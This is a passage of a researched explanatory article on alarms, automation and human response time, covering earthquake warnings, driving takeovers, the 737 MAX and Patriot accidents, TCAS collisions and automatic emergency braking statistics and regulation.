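All three studies used recordings, so they do not show whether nurses would respond faster or more patients would survive. Clinics already use a commercial filter for patients with implanted heart monitors, which send recordings for staff to review later. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* examined data from 140 US clinics, where the filter hides episodes that it classifies as false. The study mainly measured unnecessary alerts, workload and staff costs. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm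 to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) compared the same patients in the 12 months before and after several clinics switched on the same company's filter.

These clinics benefit from fewer alerts, but their staff review recordings later and do not have to respond within seconds. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reviewed nine studies of ways to manage alarms in intensive care, such as adjusting limits and training staff. The studies mostly reported fewer alarms and less fatigue, and rarely measured what happened to patients.

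### Why early earthquake alerts are often unnecessary

Earthquake warning systems detect an earthquake near its source and send alerts that travel faster than the shaking. Those in Japan and on the US west coast estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, then use a formula to calculate how strongly the ground will shake elsewhere.

A large earthquake starts out looking like a small one and grows as the break spreads along the fault, which can take more than a minute. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) explain in *The limits of earthquake early warning* why this rules out long warnings of strong shaking. The ground shakes strongly only if the earthquake is close or very large. Shaking from a close earthquake arrives almost at once, and with a distant one, the system has to wait for it to become large while the waves are already travelling.

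Minson and colleagues calculated the warning times for a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and spreads south towards San Francisco. They assumed a perfect system that adds no delay. The thresholds are expected ground accelerations, as percentages of gravity.

| Alert when the expected shaking reaches | Warning in San Francisco before shaking of that strength |
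|---|---|
| 2% (light) | 48 s |
| 5% | 33 s |
| 10% | 19 s |
| 20% (very strong) | 8 s |

To give the longest warning, the system must send an alert when it expects only light shaking. At that point, 20 seconds after the start, the earthquake has reached magnitude 7 and is more likely to stop than to grow to magnitude 8. If it stops early enough, people in San Francisco may feel almost nothing. People who want more than a few seconds' notice of strong shaking must therefore accept alerts for many earthquakes that never cause it.

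### An alert without an earthquake

On 4 December 2025, phones in the western United States received an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no such earthquake had happened. The alert came from ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) earthquake warning system. The system's operations lead told the broadcaster KQED that it was the first "through and through false alert" to reach the public. In earlier errors, the earthquakes were real but alerts went to more people than necessary.

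USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation of a false earthquake alert. Software interpreted data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth was defective, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The system has safeguards against such signals, but they were not enough.

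Agreement between stations, like agreement between successive video frames, is weak evidence when the errors share a cause. In this case, a single communications fault affected three of the five stations. Nobody has time to approve an alert before it goes out. USGS is changing how the software recognises false readings while trying to keep the alerts fast.

### Would better AI remove the problem?

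Better software could remove many false alarms. Even without machine learning, a monitor that used all its channels would not have reported a stopped heart when the beats were plainly visible. Learned filters can remove more, as the results on VTaC show. But these filters are applied only to cases a monitor has already flagged, and 29% of those are genuine. A detector that examines every second of driving faces a much lower base rate. A second detector that checks the first one's alarms would help only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

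An earthquake warning system would still make some mistakes even if it had the earthquake's exact final size and location the moment the earthquake began, because the actual shaking at a given place typically differs from the calculated value by up to a factor of two in either direction (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*). Better models of the ground could reduce this uncertainty.

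In one simulation of earthquake warnings, a perfectly informed system sent an alert when it expected shaking of at least 20% of gravitational acceleration, the level at which the user would suffer damage. Excluding cases where it correctly sent no alert, 25% of outcomes were correct alerts, 12% were false alerts and 63% were misses. Most alerts were true even though strong shaking is rare. But the system missed most of the damaging shaking, because small earthquakes are so common that the few with unexpectedly strong shaking outnumber the large ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these small earthquakes but also produce more false alerts.

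### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Whether that is a good exchange depends on what people do when they receive an alert. *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning*, a review, gives a formula from Minson's work for the share of losses that a warning system saves, after subtracting the cost of responding to alerts:

(1 − (f + 1)/r) / (m + 1)

In this formula, f is the number of false alerts for each correct one, m is the number of misses for each correct alert, and r is the loss a timely response prevents divided by the cost of responding. The result is positive only if r is greater than f + 1. If 1% of alerts are correct, responding is worthwhile when it prevents a loss more than 100 times its cost.

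Suppose a threshold is so low that the system misses nothing but gives 99 false alerts for each correct one. If r is 1,000, the system cuts users' losses by 90%. The more accurate alerts from the simulation would cut losses by only 28%, because of missed events. If r is 50, the accurate alerts still cut losses by about 28%, but the low threshold doubles them compared with having no warning system.

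Taking cover under a table after an earthquake alert takes almost no effort. In a USGS press release, the seismologist Men-Andrin Meier also lists slowing trains, putting down saws and chemicals, and moving away from warehouse racks as responses. If each unnecessary stop is expensive, operators may do better with a high alert threshold or without the alerts.

The formula assumes that people respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first, but hospital experience gives reason to doubt this. How often alerts come may matter as much as how many are true. Moderate earthquakes near any given city are infrequent, while an intensive care nurse hears an alarm every eight minutes from each bed. Minson and colleagues suggest that unnecessary earthquake alerts can serve as practice for a damaging earthquake. An automatic system that slows trains does not become less responsive after many false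 alerts, so it can use a lower threshold than people would tolerate, as long as passengers accept the delays.

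## When can a person still step in?

People respond fastest when they know exactly what is coming and what to do. Someone waiting to press a button when a light comes on needs about 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. Braking takes longer because the foot has to change pedals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which participants braked on average 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds.

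People take longer to react when they are surprised. The psychologist Marc Green reviewed braking studies in 2000 and concluded that drivers need about 1.5 seconds to react when something unexpectedly enters their path. Some need much longer, so US road designers allow 2.5 seconds, which covers at least nine out of ten drivers.

All these people were already watching for something or driving, but someone who has let the car drive for half an hour may be doing neither.

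### Taking over from an automated car

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of *takeover*, the return of control from the machine to a person during operation. The studies had 4,556 participants and reported 520 average takeover times, each for a different experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, where the standard deviation between drivers was 9.3 seconds.

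The table shows how the average changed when researchers varied one condition within the same study. The figures for closed eyes and for the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
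| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual signal | −1.41 s |

Drivers who had more time used more of it, for example to check their mirrors. Takeover time therefore depends on how rushed the driver was as well as how fast they could react. This may be why age had no clear effect, although older people have slower reflexes.

The experiments probably make drivers look faster than they would be on the road. Participants knew they were in a study, most took over more than once, and the averages excluded those who never reacted. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may react more slowly because they are in no real danger.

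*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, includes 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. Drivers took an average of only 1.14 seconds to take over. They were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so this average is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a message would take over.

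### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Liang and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. Some measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Drivers take about the same time to do this in very different situations, probably because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. Others measure until the first deliberate input, which usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The review uses the second definition.

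The second measure depends on how much the driver has to take in. In one experiment in the review, young drivers without a second task took over after 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Their hands had no further to travel in dense traffic, so they presumably spent the extra 0.9 seconds looking around and deciding.

Even a deliberate input may be wrong. Studies in this area often give drivers seven seconds to take over, but a 2013 experiment found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation with that much time. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a short takeover time can be a bad sign, because drivers under pressure sometimes react quickly by braking or swerving violently.

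In an experiment by some of the same researchers, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the alert. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, but recognising an alert to take over is much easier than working out what the lorry in the next lane is about to do.

### The slow end of human response

A person can act as a safeguard only if

time left after the alarm > slow end of human response + the machine's own acting time

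The last term is needed because the danger doesn't end when the driver touches the brake pedal. For a car that has to stop, this term is the v/(2a) in the earlier formula for the available time. For a car braking from 120 km/h at 9 m/s², it is 1.9 seconds, not counting the time the brakes need to build up pressure.

Takeover times, like computing times, have a long tail of slow responses. In the review's example, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took an average of 3.66 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. The table assumes their times followed a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail.

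| Drivers the alarm should protect | Response time | Alarm needed before impact at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with the average response time | 3.7 s | 5.5 s |
| 95% | 6.0 s | 7.8 s |
| 99% | 7.5 s | 9.3 s |
| 99.9% | 9.6 s | 11.5 s |

The experiment gave drivers 7 seconds at 120 km/h. That was more than enough for the average driver, but about one in nine would have started braking too late to stop. A driver could also swerve if the next lane was free.

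The slowest responses are probably even slower in reality than this estimate suggests, because the experiment could not record a response later than the collision and none of the participants had fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues say that accidents may come from such extreme cases and that their data cannot establish a safe time budget. They also found that conditions with a longer average response time had a larger spread (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows the typical driver tends to delay the slowest drivers even more.

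Liang and colleagues suggest calculating the time budget as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In ten studies that recommended a budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. But eight of the ten recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested, so the figure partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test.

A longer time budget can also do harm, because drivers who see no danger may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm. The review therefore favours predicting each driver's takeover time from the traffic, the steering and pedal sensors, and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze. A prediction of the average takeover time would still be too short for about half of the drivers it applies to, and the buffer would have to cover the difference.

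For some of the dangers in earlier sections, this rule means a person can't step in at all. In the hidden-child case, the driver has 0.8 seconds before the brakes must take hold, less time than participants needed to brake for a stop sign they were expecting. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) cites a definition with the same condition: people have meaningful control over a machine only if they can make an informed choice in adequate time.

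### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crews had minutes to respond, and both aircraft crashed. A fixed-rule program called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed again five seconds later. Two other switches cut off the stabiliser's electric motor.

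NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and take "immediate action" to counter it. Boeing also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, including using the cut-off switches. US certification guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. Partly on this basis, Boeing classified the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

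Boeing had tested the failure in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of an imminent stall. The crews also received alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each of these had its own possible explanation and checklist.

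In October 2018, the automatic system on Lion Air flight 610 pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push, though not fully at the end, and all 189 people on board died. The pilots reacted quickly enough, but they never performed the procedure that would have stopped the pushes.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, apparently used the cut-off switches. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight data suggest that the motor was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

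Another Lion Air crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before it crashed, and survived. The captain noticed the automatic movement and used the cut-off switches to stop the trim motor. He switched the motor back on, saw the problem return and switched the motor off for the rest of the flight. The pilots worked through three checklists and flew to their destination with manual trim.

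Working from preliminary accident reports, the NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers assess a failure together with every alert it can cause, and that cockpits show more clearly which action comes first. Boeing had estimated the human response time in the rule above with one symptom present, but the crews had to deal with all the symptoms at once.

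### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system. Its radar and computer track aircraft and missiles, classify them by fixed criteria such as speed and flight path, and guide interceptors towards them. Depending on the mode, the operators either approve each launch or decide whether to stop one the computer has begun. Either way, they rely heavily on the computer's classification.

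On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and so would have been heading for the battery. Ten days later, the Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

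A British board of inquiry found that the battery crew in the Tornado case had about a minute to decide. That is a long time in this field, but the crew had little information to check the classification against. The Tornado's electronic identification had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding air traffic. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

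The board also criticised the training, which taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but spent little time on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting would have seemed reckless.

In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force reported a similar view of the crews' trust. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited defence against heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With up to 60 batteries watching those flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would help only if operators also had independent information, since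 looking longer at the same wrong label would not have saved either aircraft.

### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Psychologists call this kind of trust *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine indicates without checking it against other evidence. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crews did, or overlook a danger because the machine has not reported it.

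Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the second effect in 1999 with students in a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid missed six of these events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the missed events, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. In effect, students used the aid in place of checking the gauges, although it was meant to support that checking.

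*Loss of vigilance* has a different cause. People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, even when no machine is helping them. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and about 25% after that.

A good automatic driver creates both conditions, since it gives people good reason to trust it and almost nothing to do. In the statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, drivers who had to keep monitoring the road took over in about 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for those whose system allowed them to do other things. That advantage depends on drivers actually watching the road, which the operator in Tempe did not do. The meta-analysis could not test how takeover times change over long, uneventful drives,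 because too few studies had recorded how long the car drove itself before the takeover.

### How aircraft collision advisories use the pilot's time

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, lets pilots respond faster because they don't have to work out where the other aircraft is going before they climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that their instructions don't conflict.

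When the advisory comes 15 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilot takes the five seconds allowed to begin the manoeuvre, ten seconds remain. At the standard climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft gains at most 250 feet in that time. If the pilot hesitates for another five seconds, it gains at most 125 feet.

The arrangement works only if pilots know which instruction to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system. The times below are from the German accident investigation.

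| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS gives traffic advisories in both aircraft |
| 43 s | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 s | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. A member of the Tupolev's crew had mentioned that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but by then they had begun to descend on the order of the controller, who seemed to know the full situation but didn't know what TCAS had instructed.

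The crew had 36 seconds, seven times as long as TCAS assumes a pilot needs, but their two instructions contradicted each other and the rules did not make clear which to follow. The investigators listed the descent against the TCAS resolution advisory among the immediate causes, but also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller orders the opposite.

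### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, worked as designed. It gave the pilots a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation from the investigation (Wagner, 2026).

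No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent. The pilots therefore had an alert but no instruction, and their rules prohibited them from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. They could only look for the helicopter in the dark while lining up to land. The controller never told them about it, according to NTSB slides (2026), and they could not hear the helicopter's radio calls, which were on another frequency.

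The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), traces the 900-foot limit to early versions of TCAS, which produced resolution advisories against aircraft waiting on the ground to take off. Many transponders now transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could prevent many of these advisories, but nobody lowered the limit.

Lowering the limit for resolution advisories could make a large difference. Wagner reports simulations with ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS that calculates risks as probabilities. Under the conditions of the accident, ACAS Xa gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, but that alone would still have given the pilots no instruction to follow. When the investigators also lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

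The controller also had an alarm, but he responded about six seconds after it began because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter crew. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81 to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance, and the display looks the same for a harmless conflict as for a deadly one.

Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner. Someone on board the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds while he was speaking, and the crew never received the words "pass behind". When one person gets the alarm and another has to act, the slowest human response times also include the time needed to get the message across by radio.

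### Predicting a takeover seven seconds ahead

A machine could try to give people more time to step in by predicting trouble. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, suspected that driving systems fail more often in heavy traffic, at complicated junctions or in bad weather. They compared a camera-based driving model's decisions with those of human drivers on the same roads, and trained a second model to predict where the two would differ. The differences were partly predictable, though a difference from a human driver is not necessarily a dangerous error.

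Researchers at the Technical University of Munich trained a model on 2,500 real traffic situations, using data such as speed, visibility and steering angle from BMW test cars on public roads. The model detects patterns like those that preceded earlier failures of the driving system. NVIDIA's *German Researchers Develop Early Warning AI for Self-Driving Systems* reports that it gave seven seconds' warning of situations the car could not handle, with an accuracy of over 85%. NVIDIA makes the processors the researchers used, so it has an interest in the result.

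An accuracy of 85% doesn't show how many failures the model missed or how often it warned for no reason. Suppose it is right 85% of the time whether or not a failure is coming, judges each seven-second stretch of road separately, and the car needs help once an hour. It would then miss about one failure in seven and give 77 false warnings an hour, or one every 47 seconds. The model learns from past failures, so it is likely to do worst with kinds of trouble the cars have not met before.

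Seven seconds is also too short for the slowest drivers in the earlier calculation. The prediction could still prompt drivers to put down their phones. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the request, and recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover may be urgent.

The car can also respond to a prediction by slowing down on its own. At 120 km/h, a seven-second warning comes 233 metres before the danger and leaves the driver 5.1 seconds to start braking. If an earlier, less certain prediction has already slowed the car to 90 km/h, the same distance leaves 7.9 seconds. Among drivers who were on the phone in dense traffic, the share who would brake too late falls from about one in nine to fewer than one in 150. A false prediction then makes the trip slightly longer, and nobody has to respond to it.

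## What does automatic emergency braking show about acting without the driver?

Drivers usually need more than a second to react to a surprise, and they often have less than that before a crash. Carmakers have therefore equipped many millions of cars to brake on their own. This is probably the largest field test so far of machines that act on learned perception. Current systems mostly pair a neural network with fixed braking rules, but older ones relied more on radar and hand-written rules, and the crash statistics include both.

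### Warning, partial braking and full braking

A typical system first warns the driver with a sound and a light, then brakes lightly if the driver does nothing, and finally brakes fully. The light braking slows the car, builds up pressure in the brakes and gives the driver a jolt that is hard to miss. A system that Mercedes-Benz introduced in 2009 warned the driver about 2.6 seconds before the expected impact, began partial braking at 1.6 seconds and braked fully only in the last 0.6 seconds. Many systems can also add force when the driver brakes too gently. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), the draft of the US standard, covers both this assistance and braking for the driver.

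Each step does more harm than the last if the system is wrong, which is one reason to save full braking for the end. Another is that the driver may be about to steer. An overtaking driver often heads straight at the car ahead for a moment before pulling out, and in the sensor data this looks much like a driver who has fallen asleep. Braking hard for the overtaking driver would be a false activation, even though the system had recognised everything on the road correctly. Designers have traditionally waited until steering could hardly avoid the crash, because an attentive driver would already have turned the wheel by then.

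A car takes √(2y/a) seconds to move sideways by a distance y at a constant sideways acceleration a. For 2 metres at 6 m/s², a violent swerve, that is 0.82 seconds at any speed. The time needed for braking, v/(2a), grows with speed. The table compares the two for a stationary obstacle and braking at 9 m/s².

| Speed | Latest moment to brake and still stop | Latest moment to swerve | Impact speed if full braking waits for the latest swerve |
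|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.46 s before impact | 0.82 s | No impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.82 s | No impact |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 s | 0.82 s | 47 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.54 s | 0.82 s | 69 km/h |

Up to about 53 km/h, the car can wait to brake until a swerve is no longer possible and still stop in time. At higher speeds, braking that late can only make the crash less severe. This is still worthwhile, since at 100 km/h it removes about half of the crash energy. The Uber test car in Tempe was designed without that benefit. But a system meant to prevent crashes at 80 or 100 km/h must brake while the driver could still steer away, so it will sometimes brake when the driver was about to do that.

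### Fewer rear-end crashes, and slightly fewer pedestrian crashes

The largest real-world studies come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and the non-profit MITRE analyses it. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (PARTS, 2025) covers 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers, model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched the vehicles with police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million had been in a crash, including 2.1 million in a type of crash relevant to the systems studied.

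Nobody knows how far each of these cars had travelled or in what traffic. PARTS therefore used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of exposure, assuming that a car's own emergency braking does not affect them. Cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead in 115,248 crashes and were hit from behind in 364,432, a ratio of 0.32. The ratio for cars without it was 0.76, so automatic braking corresponded to a 58% reduction. After PARTS adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the model year, the reduction was 49%.

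| | Rear-end crashes | Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction before adjustment (calculated from the counts) | 58% | 26% |
| Reduction after adjustment, with 95% confidence interval | 49% (48 to 50%) | 9% (3 to 14%) |
| Reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries | 55% | 8% |
| Change across model years | From 46% (2015–2017) to 52% (2021–2023) | No statistically significant change |

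The injury figures come from a second report on the same vehicles, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). It puts the improvement in rear-end crashes across generations at 44 to 53%, slightly more than the first report. It also estimates a 10% reduction in pedestrian crashes involving death or serious injury, but there were too few of these crashes for a reliable figure.

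Pedestrian braking probably does worse because it has less time. A car ahead is large, reflects radar well and is usually visible for many seconds, but a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van or wear dark clothes at night. PARTS did not find that lighting changed the braking's effect on pedestrian crashes, but with only 4,168 such crashes among equipped cars, it could easily have missed a difference.

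In rear-end crashes, where the numbers were much larger, the benefit was smaller in the dark, on wet roads, on bends, at intersections, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a lorry. Heavier vehicles benefited less, by about 4% for every additional 1,000 pounds (454 kg). Models that had failed a government track test of automatic braking also did worse in traffic, which is some evidence that such tests are useful.

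### What the comparison cannot rule out

Every car in the study that had automatic braking also had a collision warning, so the 49% is the combined effect of both. In some of the avoided crashes, the driver probably heard the alarm and braked, but the data don't distinguish these from the cases in which the car braked on its own.

The PARTS data also included only whether a car had left the factory with automatic braking, not whether a driver had switched it off or whether it acted before a particular crash. PARTS counted cars with the system switched off as equipped, so the measured benefit is smaller than the benefit for drivers who leave it on.

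Other problems could make the benefit look larger than it is. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy a car with safety features. Counting how often their cars are hit from behind corrects for how much time they spend in traffic, but not for how closely they follow the car ahead. Hardly any recent models lack automatic braking, so there are few cars to compare with. For model years from 2020 onwards, PARTS subtracted an estimate of how much safer new cars are even without automatic braking, and the improvement over time depends partly on that estimate.

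The comparison could also count some of the harm from false activations as a benefit. A car that brakes hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and PARTS used those crashes as its measure of exposure. If automatic braking made them 5% more common, the true reduction in rear-end striking crashes would be about 46% instead of 49%, and the reduction in pedestrian crashes would be about 4% instead of 9%.

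An error of that size would matter little for the rear-end crash estimate. The pedestrian estimate is much less certain because adjustment already reduced it from 26% to 9%, and an unmeasured cause could lower it further or raise it.

### The US standard

PARTS measured systems that manufacturers had designed largely as they liked. US standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, sets a much higher minimum. According to its text in the eCFR, the warning and automatic braking must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The tests cover a narrower range of speeds, and the car passes a run only if it doesn't touch the target.

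| Target | Speed of the tested car | Press on the brake pedal | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h | No | Day |
| Stationary car | 70–100 km/h | Yes | Day |
| Car driving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | No | Day |
| Car driving at 20 km/h | 70–100 km/h | Yes | Day |
| Car that starts braking 12 to 40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | Runs with and without | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | No | Day and dark |
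| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 km/h | No | Day |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | No | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | No | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | No | Day and dark |

In these runs, the brake pedal is deliberately pressed too weakly one second after the warning. That press alone would slow the car at 0.4 g, which from 100 km/h means a stopping distance of 98 metres, compared with 43 metres for hard braking at 9 m/s². The system has to supply the rest of the braking. The runs represent a driver who has understood the danger but doesn't brake hard enough. The standard's stated purpose is to reduce crashes in which the driver brakes too weakly or not at all.

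The test runs in the dark use the low beams and, separately, the high beams, so a car that recognises people only with its high beams on would fail.

A car can brake unnecessarily at just under 0.25 g, slowing by almost 9 km/h every second, and still pass the false-activation tests, which use a steel plate and a gap between two parked cars.

The standard also limits what the driver can change. Manufacturers may not offer a control that switches the system off or weakens it below the required level, except for police vehicles, towing and low-range four-wheel drive. The system must also return to full performance each time the driver starts the car, with a few similar exceptions.

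### What the tests leave out

The tests exclude many of the situations in which PARTS found smaller benefits. They take place without rain or fog, on a straight and nearly level road with no debris, dips or large cracks. The sensors are clean, and the car never drives towards a low sun. The targets do not include motorcycles, cyclists or lorries, and the tests with a car ahead take place only in daylight.

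The car also never passes under a bridge, a gantry or an overhead sign, and nothing except the test objects is within 7.4 metres of either side of its path. These exclusions make the runs easier to repeat, but they also remove some well-known causes of false activation, so a system that brakes under bridges could pass both false-activation tests. A radar that measures height poorly may register a bridge as an object on the road, and on a bend, a guard rail can lie straight ahead of the car.

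The standard requires early braking at high speed, but none of its tests include a driver who intends to steer, so they don't measure how often early braking interrupts someone who had the situation under control.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers and companies that finish or modify vehicles would have until September 2032. The agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, explains that model year 2025 cars struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light in preliminary government tests. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected."

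The two-year extension is still a proposal, although the press release's headline reads like a decision and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports it as one. The public has 60 days from formal publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stays in force unless NHTSA adopts a final rule. The agency also wants comments and data on whether the requirements are practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking, so more than the date may change. However, the agency could not easily abandon the standard. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that a 2021 law requires the government to set minimum performance standards but lets the transport department choose the effective date.

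Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, quotes another reason from the proposal in its article *NHTSA*. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency fears they could not certify some models in time and would have to stop selling them.

Manufacturers had wanted more than a delay. In 2024 they and others petitioned the agency to reconsider the rule. The agency corrected and clarified a few details but denied the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and others, sued in early 2025. According to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, the case is still pending, and the group considers the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. It calls the requirement to avoid contact at up to 100 km/h unrealistic. Its head,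 John Bozzella, welcomed the proposal but warned that without substantial changes, cars would brake unpredictably and confuse their drivers.

The table of braking and swerving times supports part of this objection. At 80 km/h, a car that has to stop without the driver's help must start full braking at least 0.4 seconds before it becomes too late to swerve, and earlier if the brakes build up force slowly. The objection is weaker at 100 km/h, because the driver in that test is already braking and is therefore less likely to be overtaking. This gives the system better evidence that the driver wants help.

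Safety groups see no need for the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that the industry had more than five years to prepare and that, according to NHTSA, 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. The group, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and police organisations, finds the delay especially hard to understand because the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

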